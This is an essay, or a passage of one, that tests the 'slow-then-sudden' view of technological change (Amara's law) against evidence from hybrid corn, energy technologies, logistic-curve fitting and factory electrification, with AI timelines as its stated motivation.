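# Does technological change lag and then surge? The forecasting record and what it implies for AI timelines

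## What the slow-then-sudden claim says and how to test it

Many people who follow technology believe that a new invention disappoints for years and then quickly changes a great deal. This slow-then-sudden pattern appears in writing about steam engines, electricity and the internet, and lately in arguments about AI timelines. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability, such as a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. Skeptics can point to the years of disappointment and enthusiasts to the surge that follows, and both can quote the same sentence, usually called Amara's law.

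### Where the saying comes from

In 1970 the American engineer Roy Amara (1925–2007) became president of the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the institute, has the wording people now usually quote. According to it, people "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but expect too little of it over the long run.

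Nobody seems able to show when Amara first said it. *Amara's Law*, an entry on the curiosities website Futility Closet, dates it to 1978 but gives no source. The science writer Matt Ridley reported the recollections of Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984, in a column for the London *Times*, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo expected the first instance to be in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. He was certain that he had noted the remark in his own unpublished journals in the mid-1980s. He also said that Amara did not name the law, considered it more an observation than a law, and was a little uncomfortable being credited with it.

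The name "Amara's Law" was in writing by June 12, 2001, when Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future used it in an email correcting a newsletter that had credited the saying to Saffo. Dalton added that people at the institute disagreed about the exact wording. Atkins (2001) reposted the email to a mailing list in *Amara's law*. So the attribution to Amara rests on colleagues' memories, which agree with one another, and the date of the saying is a guess.

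The idea is older than the name. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and pioneer of interactive computing, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate "what can be done in one year" and underestimate "what can be done in five or ten years." He called this a "modern maxim," so he was not claiming it as his own. Bill Gates's version, in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, used two years and ten years, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Saffo thought vaguer forms went back to the early 1900s.

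These versions do not all mean the same thing. Licklider's maxim is about what people can get done, and it could be true for reasons unrelated to technology. The British Psychological Society described University of Oslo experiments in which people estimated how much work they would finish in a fixed period. They expected to be less productive over a long period than over a short one. Such people would tend to promise too much for the week and too little for the year. But the experiments were about people's estimates of their own work, which are very different from the effect of the steam engine on an economy.

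Amara's version does concern the effects of technology, but it includes no dates. That makes it hard to refute, because a believer can always say that a disappointing technology's long run has not arrived yet.

Ridley put dates on the claim, so his version, unlike the original, can be shown to be wrong. He says people expect too much of an innovation over its first decade, too little over two decades, and about the right amount at fifteen years. If expectations start above the real effect and end below it, they must match it at some point, and Ridley guessed that "these days" this happens at year fifteen. His own examples fit that number only loosely. He counts the internet's fifteen years from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a world of linked computers, and remarks that the vision looked overrated fifteen years later, when the dot-com bubble burst. By his rule,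 people should have been judging it correctly at that point. He also says the light bulb, dynamo, turbine and motor were perfected by 1885 but factories changed only in the early decades of the next century, which is a wait of more than fifteen years.

### Three claims in one saying

People who repeat the saying may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

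The adoption claim is about the world: the use of a technology, or its effect, starts slowly and later rises fast. Saffo was fond of the slow half. In a conversation with Adler (1997), in *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview*, he said that the way people adopt technology had not changed substantially in four centuries, and he quoted a rule that an old cowboy had taught him as a child: "never mistake a clear view for a short distance." The usual picture of the whole process is the S-curve, a line that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling, for instance when every household that wants a telephone has one. (The logistic curve is the standard formula for it.)

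An S-curve can look sudden even when there is no sudden change in the underlying process. Suppose one household in a thousand owns some device and the number of owners doubles every year. After six years about 6 percent of households own it, and hardly anyone has noticed. Three years later 51 percent own it, although the growth rate has not changed.

The error claim, which is what Amara's law literally states, is that forecasters expect too much in the short run and too little in the long run. Testing it requires knowing the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The horizon is easy to confuse with the age of the technology. A 1998 forecast about the internet in 2005 has a horizon of seven years, although the internet was much older than seven by then. Ridley's fifteen years could refer to either, and the two are equal only for forecasts made when the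 technology is invented.

The jump claim is that some measure of a technology's performance, such as its speed, cost or accuracy, suddenly improves far beyond its past trend. Neither Amara nor Licklider mentioned performance. People add that idea when they hear "and then everything changed" and picture a laboratory breakthrough. The difference matters for AI timelines because they are about what AI will be able to do, whereas Amara's law is about the effects of a technology once it exists.

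An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A company launches a household water filter. Each year another 2 percent of households buy one, so 10 percent own one after five years, 30 percent after fifteen and 60 percent after thirty. The filter improves by the same small amount every year. At the launch, analysts forecast that 20 percent of households will own one in year five and that sales will then slow, with ownership reaching 30 percent in year fifteen and staying there.

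The error claim is true here. The analysts forecast twice the actual figure at five years, the right figure at fifteen, and half the actual figure at thirty, which is the pattern Ridley describes. The adoption claim is false because ownership rose in a straight line, and the jump claim is false because the filter improved steadily. The "slow then sudden" pattern came entirely from the analysts' expectations. The reverse is also possible. If ownership followed a perfect S-curve that everyone predicted, the adoption claim would be true and the error claim false.

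### The economic reasoning behind Amara's law

*Amara's Law*, a May 2026 column from the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro* reprinted on Digitopoly, offers an economist's explanation for why forecasters err in this direction. It proposes one mechanism for the short run and another for the long run.

In the short run, friction slows adoption. Engineers design a product where the problem is clear and everyone wants the same thing, but the organizations that adopt it have departments with their own budgets and priorities. The product has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the quiet resistance of people with settled routines. The columnist's example is VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but the colored overlays sold them on the product because they could show them to patients, who often leave with a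 diagnosis and without treatment. The company learned this only by dealing with dentists. Such learning takes several rounds, and early use falls short of what the designers expected.

In the long run, the frictions wear down and people build complements, which are other products, rules and habits that make the technology worth more. Digital music is the main example. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licenses to cover it and no workable way to pay. A newer audio format came with a more predictable licensing scheme, Apple built the iPod and iTunes on it, and over two decades streaming services combined licensing, subscriptions and music discovery into one system. Someone who looked at the lawsuits and falling revenues of the Napster years could reasonably have concluded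 that digital music was overrated. The columnist attributes both errors to focusing on the technology and neglecting the economy around it. The columnist applies the same argument to large language models, saying that people now look at direct gains such as faster computation, while the larger effects will come as firms reorganize around the tools, and that nobody can forecast those effects.

The friction half of this claim is more convincing. Friction can only slow a technology down, so a forecaster who ignores it will guess too high. Long-run errors can go either way. A forecaster who fails to foresee later complements will guess too low, but one who fails to foresee a better rival, a safety scare or a hostile law will guess too high. If nobody can foresee how the pieces will combine, as the columnist says, then long-run forecasts should be far off, but not necessarily too low.

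The columnist also chose two technologies that eventually succeeded, digital music and the commercial internet, and it is easy to call early trouble "just a delay" when one knows that it ended. The column contains no technology that failed because of friction, no set of dated forecasts and no count of how often the law holds, so it illustrates the law and explains why it might be true but doesn't test it. If anything, the music example is evidence against the jump claim, because MP3 had solved the technical problem before the long delay began.

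### What would count against each claim

Technologies that surge with almost no slow years would count against the adoption claim, and technologies that lag and never surge would count against it at least as much. The second kind also makes the pattern hard to use for prediction, because the early, flat part of an S-curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is 90 percent of households or 2 percent. In 1997 Saffo spoke of all the things people were "still waiting for that seemed so obvious in 1980." Some of them may have been on their way, but their lateness was not evidence that they were.

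Evidence against the jump claim would be performance measures that stayed on their old trend throughout the years when a technology became important.

The strongest evidence against the error claim would be technologies that forecasters overestimated at every horizon, and there is some reason to expect that these exist. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) concluded that 1960s futurologists had exaggerated how fast the world was changing because they were misled by one extraordinary sector, electronics. If that is right, people may underestimate long-run change in computers but not in technology generally. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) scored predictions about the end of the century from a well-known 1967 book. Fewer than half came true, although the forecasters had expected nearly all of them to, which is an overestimate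 at a horizon of about thirty years.

Swapping examples can't settle any of this because it doesn't reveal the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including forgotten ones. Suppose a hundred inventions disappoint for ten years and ten of them then take off. The base rate of a surge after a disappointing decade is 10 percent. But the ten are famous and most of the ninety are forgotten, so a person going by memory might put it at 80 or 90 percent. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases are picked, or survive, for a reason tied to the outcome. Researchers can avoid it by choosing cases with a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every product of a certain kind that went on sale in a given decade, and then checking the outcomes.

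To find out which ways of predicting the future work, Luu took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing them personally. This helps guard against picking people who support a particular conclusion, but not completely, since one way to become a well-known futurist is to make a striking prediction that comes true.

Testing the error claim also requires forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with a date and a definite quantity. Without them, one has to reconstruct what people used to expect, which is hard to do well once the outcome is known. Even a direct quotation can be misread, as Ridley's treatment of the human genome project shows. When the first draft was announced in 2000, Bill Clinton said it was "now conceivable" that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. Ridley cites this as early hype that looked foolish ten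 years later, when genomics had delivered little medicine. But Clinton was talking about two generations on, and said only that the thing was conceivable, so his remark was not a short-run forecast that could have failed by then.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to grade himself every year for 32 years. In the first review, Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged, including its typos, and added a column of comments. Anybody can check what he expected, for when, and whether he was too early or too late.

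## Adoption curves from hybrid corn to solar panels

The adoption claim is the easiest of the three to check because it requires only a yearly count of a technology's users, not a written forecast. Economists have such counts for tractors, telephones, power plants and many other technologies, and one of the most studied sets covers hybrid corn seed.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, made by crossing inbred lines, yields some 15 to 20 percent more than the open-pollinated corn farmers grew before. G. H. Shull suggested the method in 1908, and ten years later Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station worked out how to produce the seed at a practical cost. Yet in 1933, when the US Department of Agriculture began tracking them, hybrids covered only about 0.1 percent of the nation's corn acreage. In Iowa the share then rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940.

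The spread of hybrid corn looks like a textbook case of slow, then sudden adoption. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), a doctoral dissertation in economics, found large differences between Iowa and the rest of the country. It fitted the same S-shaped curve to 31 states and described each state with three numbers: the eventual level of adoption (the ceiling), the year in which hybrids reached a tenth of it, and the speed of the rise. At a speed of 1.0, hybrids took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling, and at 0.5 they took eight.

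| State | Year at a tenth of the ceiling | Speed of the rise | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% |

Griliches thought southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late mostly because they lacked suitable seed, not because they were slow to change. A hybrid bred for Iowa was of little use in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different. Breeders had to start again for each region, and the South had few good hybrids before the mid-1940s. Griliches used yield trial records to find the year in which hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in each area. Farmers reached a tenth of the ceiling in almost the same order across areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the average gap between the two dates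 was about two years. So for most of Alabama's slow years, its farmers had few hybrids worth planting.

Differences in profit explained much of the rest. Seed companies first entered the areas with the most corn per acre of farmland. Farmers switched faster where the land was better, because a 15 to 20 percent gain adds more bushels to a field that already yields a lot. Even in Iowa, almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrids the first time. Where corn did poorly, the switch stopped partway. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that adoption in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had already leveled off at 30 to 60 percent.

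One forecast survives from the years of slow adoption. In March 1925, Henry Wallace, who founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed the following year, wrote in a farm paper that nobody yet had any hybrid seed for sale. Of the coming revolution he wrote, "I am certain that it will come within 10 or 15 years." Iowa's surge came 10 to 15 years after he wrote. Hybrid corn therefore fits the adoption claim well, but its one dated forecast does not support the error claim. That is only one forecast, and people remember it because it was right.

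### What the logistic curve does by itself

Much of the slow-then-sudden look comes from the shape of the curve that Griliches fitted. The logistic curve has the formula

y(t) = K / (1 + ((K − y₀) / y₀) · e^(−rt))

where y(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted after t years, y₀ is the share at the start, K is the ceiling, and r is the rate at which use would grow if there were no ceiling. At any moment the number of users is growing at a proportional rate of r(1 − y/K) a year. That is almost exactly r when hardly anyone has adopted, half of r when adoption is halfway to the ceiling, and close to zero near the top.

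Suppose r is 0.5 a year, the speed in Georgia's cornfields, and the starting share is 0.1 percent.

| Year | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% |
| 14 | 52% | 9% |
| 20 | 96% | 10% |

With the 100 percent ceiling, the number of users grows by 65 percent in the first year, but this is easy to miss because it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Between years 13 and 14 the number grows by only 31 percent, but that adds 12 points, nearly two hundred times as much. On an ordinary chart, adoption seems to take off around year 10. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step upward means multiplying by the same amount, the line is steepest at the start and flattens from then on.

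So the weak form of the adoption claim, in which only the yearly gains speed up, is nearly automatic, as in the earlier example of a device whose owners doubled every year. Griliches called his choice of formula somewhat arbitrary and noted that an S is the simplest reasonable path for something that must start at 0 and cannot pass 100 percent. His fits were excellent, but he chose each ceiling by eye and left out all the years below 5 percent and above 95 percent of it, so the good fit is no evidence about the slowest years.

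A stronger form of the claim is that the proportional growth rate itself rises after a slow period. Hybrid corn probably supports this, at least from the farmers' side, because they could not adopt the seed until it was available and then adopted it quickly.

### How long the slow years last

Household goods vary widely in how long their slow start lasts. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, collected US figures for eighteen products, most of them for the home. On average, a product gained 1.0 percentage point a year until 10 percent of its possible buyers had one, 3.8 points a year from there to 30 percent, and 5.4 points a year from 30 to 50 percent, which is the pattern the adoption claim predicts. But the dishwasher, on sale from 1912, took fifty years to reach 10 percent, while the DVD player took three. The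 dishwasher also never had much of a surge, and after passing 30 percent it slowed to less than one point a year.

Woo and Magee also had performance data for the technology inside each product. Products spread faster when that technology was improving faster, especially early on, but the improvement did not come in a burst. Car ownership took off while engines improved at a roughly steady rate. Their power per dollar rose by an average of about 13 percent a year, both up to the time when 10 percent of US households had a car and over the longer period up to 50 percent ownership.

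The formative phase of a technology is the time between its first use and the start of its large-scale growth. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, estimated its length for sixteen energy technologies. They measured from the year a company first sold the technology as a continuing series rather than a one-off to the year 2.5 percent of the potential market had adopted it. The average was 22 years and the median was 20. Fluid catalytic cracking, which refineries use to break heavy oil into gasoline, took 4 years, jet aircraft took 7, cars 23 and stationary steam engines 85. Without steam engines, the average drops to about 18.

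These figures depend heavily on the chosen start date. Inventors built wind turbines in the late 1880s, but Bento and Wilson count from 1977, when Danish makers began selling them in series, which gives 15 years. Using the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end gives 115 years for wind and an average of 75 across all sixteen technologies.

Bento and Wilson looked for factors that predict a shorter phase and found few. They stress that technologies that fit into an existing system, as wind turbines fit into a power grid, averaged 17 years, while those that needed new habits or infrastructure averaged 31. This result is weak because the two groups contain only five and six technologies, the researchers sorted them by judgment, and the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. Without the steam engine, the slower group's average falls to about 20 years, close to the other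 group's 17.

A technology's size, price and lifetime did not predict the length of its formative phase, and recent technologies did not have clearly shorter phases than old ones. War may matter more. Catalytic cracking, jets and nuclear power are large and complicated, so one would expect them to take a long time, but their phases were among the shortest. Bento and Wilson attribute this to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their patents and know-how.

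Energy technologies have a further delay because builders usually make many small units before they make large ones. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling*, found that an industry's fastest growth can come as much as 20 years after its units grow in size. He warned that it is risky for policies to push for large units before a period of experimenting with small ones. Bento and Wilson give examples of pushes that failed in the early 1980s, including the American breeder reactor and the rapid enlargement of wind turbines in Germany and the Netherlands.

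The data include none of those failures. Bento and Wilson chose sixteen energy technologies that had all reached the mass market, and left those that never spread for future research. All eighteen of Woo and Magee's products had passed 50 percent. The 22 years is therefore the average wait for technologies that eventually succeeded, and it can't be used to estimate the chance that a technology now in its twenty-second slow year will ever take off. Bento and Wilson say that their work cannot be used to judge new technologies in advance, partly because some of their measures require knowing where the technology ended up.

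### Adoption across countries

The longest lag in this literature is between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that this lag averaged 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the list to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, and estimated an average of 41 years.

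The 45-year average covers many countries, and a technology can be common in the country where it started before it reaches others. The average therefore mostly reflects spread between countries, and it doesn't show that inventions go unused for 45 years and then take off. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Bento and Wilson saw no clear speeding up, but they measured how long a technology takes to get going in its first market. Both findings can be true, because spread between countries can get faster while growth in the first market stays as slow as before.

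A technology's arrival in a country is only part of its adoption. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the delay before a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country then uses it, for 25 technologies that the paper calls major. According to *How do new technologies diffuse*, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow the logistic curve when one measures how much people use them. The reason is clear with electricity, where the share of homes with a connection cannot pass 100 percent but the power each home uses has no such limit. The S-curve therefore describes the number of adopters much better than the amount of use. Productivity gains may come later still, as they did with electric motors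 in factories.

### Wind and solar power

Wind and solar power make a better test in one respect, because the data include countries where the technology has not taken off. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical procedure to find the point in each country's record where growth changed from erratic to consistent, whereas most earlier work chose a threshold by judgment. This takeoff came at a median of 0.8 percent of the country's electricity for onshore wind and 1 percent for solar. By 2023, 63 countries had reached takeoff for wind and 90 for solar.

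This supports the adoption claim more than a plain logistic curve does. Before takeoff, wind and solar costs are high, projects fail, and growth is not simply the low end of a smooth curve. Jakhmola and colleagues found so little regularity in those years that they exclude them from their projections.

Takeoff dates vary widely between countries. The *Supplementary Information* to Jakhmola and colleagues' paper dates the takeoff of onshore wind to 1991 in Denmark, 2006 in the United States and 2022 in Saudi Arabia. The earliest solar takeoffs are in Germany and Spain in 2008, and 48 of the 90 fall in 2020 and 2021. Some of that bunching may come from the method, which dates Belgium's solar takeoff to 2021, whereas *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) had put it in 2011. Since two studies can differ by ten years on a past takeoff, a claim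 such as "solar took off after so many years" should include a definition of takeoff.

After takeoff, adoption often departs from the smooth top half of an S-curve too. In many countries growth speeds up, settles at a fairly steady pace and then goes through new spurts, often when a government changes its subsidies or rules. Jakhmola and colleagues found that the growth of wind or solar in Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China slowed, apparently permanently, and then resumed faster than before.

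The supplement also charts global use of other energy sources, several of which never surged. Geothermal power and power from wood waste have been around for many decades, and each still has well under 1 percent of its market. Their early numbers were small and rising, just as solar's were.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

In the worked example, the technology that will reach everyone has 1.2 percent of the market in year 5, and the one that will stop at a tenth of the market has 1.1 percent. An ordinary survey could miss a difference that small.

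A forecaster does not know r in advance either, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the forecaster assumes a 100 percent ceiling and lowers r slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. The curve starts at 0.1 percent and reaches 1.1 percent in year 5, as does the curve for the technology with the 10 percent ceiling. The two curves are never more than 0.02 percentage points apart over those five years, but in year 20 the forecaster's curve is at 94 percent and the technology's is at 10 percent.

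Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that very different values of the unknowns produce nearly the same data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the problem is so hard to avoid with sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. While y is tiny compared with the ceiling, the term (1 − y/K) is almost 1, so the curve is almost a pure exponential that depends only on r. Early data can therefore be used to estimate the growth rate and very little else, while data from near the top can be used to estimate the ceiling but no longer the growth rate.

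In theory, three perfectly accurate points would fix a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic, which early data can't confirm. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve that grows as an exact exponential until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even endless perfect data from the first half would contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, if enthusiasts buy a product first and everyone else has different needs, early sales may give no information about whether the rest will buy.

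Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters who fit the curve anyway tend to place the turning point, where growth stops accelerating, too close to the present, and to bias the ceiling toward about twice the current level. Their examples include a long run of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that put the total number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

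Jakhmola and colleagues found that errors go both ways in energy. A curve fitted before the turning point can miss it and project too much growth, while one fitted just after a first spurt may project a slowdown that turns out to be temporary. When they cut off the historical data for wind, solar and mobile phones at different years and refitted the curve, the estimated ceiling moved substantially from one cutoff to the next. (Official solar forecasts have a record of their own, which mostly erred low.)

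### When fitting does work

Fitting an adoption curve works best once the data extend past its inflection point. By the time Griliches wrote, hybrid corn adoption had levelled off in Iowa, so he could see the ceiling. Adoption was still rising in Georgia, and he wrote in 1960 that it had not yet settled in the South.

A forecast can work earlier if the ceiling is known independently. Suppose a law requires every household to replace its old electricity meter. If the rollout is logistic, adoption of 0.1 percent in year 0 and 1.2 percent in year 5 is enough to work out that r is about 0.5 and that half of all households will have the new meter shortly before year 14. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable after a curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but they trust it only where the ceiling is known from elsewhere. Otherwise the forecaster can't tell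 when the curve has passed that point, and for most new inventions the ceiling is in dispute.

Knowing the growth rate also helps in estimating the ceiling. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. A single estimate could still be far off. Knowing that the curve is symmetric helps too, because the half after the turning point is then the first half rotated by 180 degrees.

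Another approach predicts a technology's global spread from its early record in the leading countries. Jakhmola and colleagues trained a model to do this on 13,000 simulated worlds of 150 countries each. Given real data only up to 2015, the model projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2023, with a 50 percent chance of a figure between 7.1 and 8.8. The actual figure was 7 percent. The method did better than simple curve fitting for all five technologies they tried, including nuclear power and mobile phones, although all five had already spread widely enough to be worth studying.

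## Electric motors in American factories

The electric motor is the usual example of a technology that lagged and then surged. American manufacturers began running machines with motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made the episode famous in a 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity, so it was too soon to be disappointed in computers.

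### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Electric power changed factories in stages, which Devine (1983) traced through the engineering literature of the time in *From Shafts to Wires*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, which drove the machines through more belts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order suited the work better. All the shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use. When a line shaft or the engine broke, a room or the entire factory stopped.

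Owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor, which turned the same shafts through the same belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft that drove one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A shop could stop its shafts when it had no work, and architects could put departments in separate wings that belts from a central engine could hardly have reached.

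The last stage was unit drive, with a motor on each machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive because every motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. But unit drive eliminated the shafts, so owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, run overhead cranes where the belts had been, and add a department without rehanging shafts and belts.

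Electric motors saved factories some energy, but the larger gain was that the same workers and machines produced more. Energy made up about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so the saving was at most 0.75 percent of total cost. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent. These reports came from firms that had chosen to switch and were willing to talk about it, so the average factory would probably have gained less.

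Some engineers foresaw the switch to individual motors but expected it too early. In 1904 an engineer named G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses. Dunn's remark fits the claim that people overestimate technological change in the short run, although it is one man's opinion and "soon" is vague.

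### The numbers from 1889 to 1929

The table shows electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery, next to two productivity indexes that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick. The 1889 share comes from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000), a later defense of the 1990 essay.

| Year | Motors' share of power capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
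|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12 percent in the ten years before 1919 and by 72 percent in the ten years after. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, and by a little under 2 percent a year from then until 1937. World War I may have sharpened the contrast by delaying investment in new plants, but it can't explain all of it, because output per hour had grown by only 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914.

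Nobody collected comprehensive data on how many factories used unit drive, so Devine relied on indirect evidence that it became the main system only after World War I. Before then, engineers were still debating it, toolmakers had only begun to design machines around motors, and few factories could buy cheap electricity. Manufacturers generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of it.

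David's 1990 essay attributed the delay mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants." Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes this passage to draw the same comparison with AI. An owner could add motors to a working steam plant and gain little, or scrap good equipment and gain more. The price of power mattered too. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

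### The productivity J-curve

Some of the lag may lie in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard way of measuring total factor productivity:

g_A = g_Y − s_K · g_K − s_N · g_N

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K and g_N are the growth of capital and labor, and s_K and s_N are the shares of output that go to each. Productivity growth, g_A, is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labor does not explain. The method works only if statisticians count all the output and all the capital. A firm that adopts a major new technology also spends money on training, new procedures and redesigned work, which are valuable assets but rarely appear in the accounts.

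Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year of a changeover, ten of them plan a new layout, and the factory makes 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm has produced a layout worth something. The next year all 100 workers are back at their machines and make 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28 percent. Both changes are exaggerated, and would be smaller if statisticians counted the layout as output in the first year and as capital in the second.

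Measured productivity growth across an economy is too low while firms are building up such hidden assets and too high when the assets raise output, so a graph of the error looks like a J. The error disappears in the long run, even if firms keep investing, because the uncounted output and the uncounted capital eventually grow at the same rate.

To estimate the hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared firms' stock market values with the assets on their books. If the market valued a dollar of computer equipment at much more than a dollar, they attributed part of the excess to the training and reorganization that came with it. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that US total factor productivity would be 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017 if assets related to computer hardware and software were counted. The method assumes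 that stock prices correctly reflect what firms' assets are worth.

"The Productivity J-Curve" cites factory electrification as an example of the J-curve but does not estimate it. The historical figures fit only partly. An index of output per unit of capital fell from 100 in 1879 to 70 in 1899, when motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factory power, so hidden investment in electrification can't have caused much of that fall. The J-curve also doesn't explain why so few factories had switched by 1899. It could explain part of the weak growth between 1909 and 1919, when many factories were converting, but nobody has the records of planning and training costs that would show how much.

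### Earlier gains where power was cheap

David and Devine worked mostly with national figures, which can hide factories that gained early. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines did not reach far, so a factory near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap electricity years before others. Industries that used a lot of power benefited more. The paper therefore compares the gap between power-intensive and other industries in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant with that gap elsewhere. This removes the effects of anything common to a whole industry or a whole county.

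Industries that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900 in places near hydropower. By 1920, productivity in those places had grown about 10 percent faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than in one at the 25th. The power-intensive industries there also added machinery and changed their mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. Fiszbein and colleagues, too, found a long lag when they ignored location and compared only industries.

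So the national lag came largely from the slow spread of cheap power, much as the South switched to hybrid corn late because it lacked suitable seed. This weakens the popular story that factory owners needed decades to learn how to use technology they already had. But the method compares places and industries, so it can't show how much electricity added to national productivity.

Factory records suggest several obstacles to electrification besides the price of power. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, assembled state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Better-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron compared changes within the same mill over time. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 percent relative to those that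 did not.

A separate comparison supports Devine's account of why motors mattered. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced about 1 percent more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and their extra machinery explained little of the gain. Damron concludes that the gain came from rearranging the work, although the reports do not describe the mills' layouts.

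In other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity. The cotton mills that ran on water, which was cheap once the wheel was in place, switched more slowly than those that ran on steam. New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 the great majority started with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and three of those had bought an existing factory.

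### How much of the surge came from electricity

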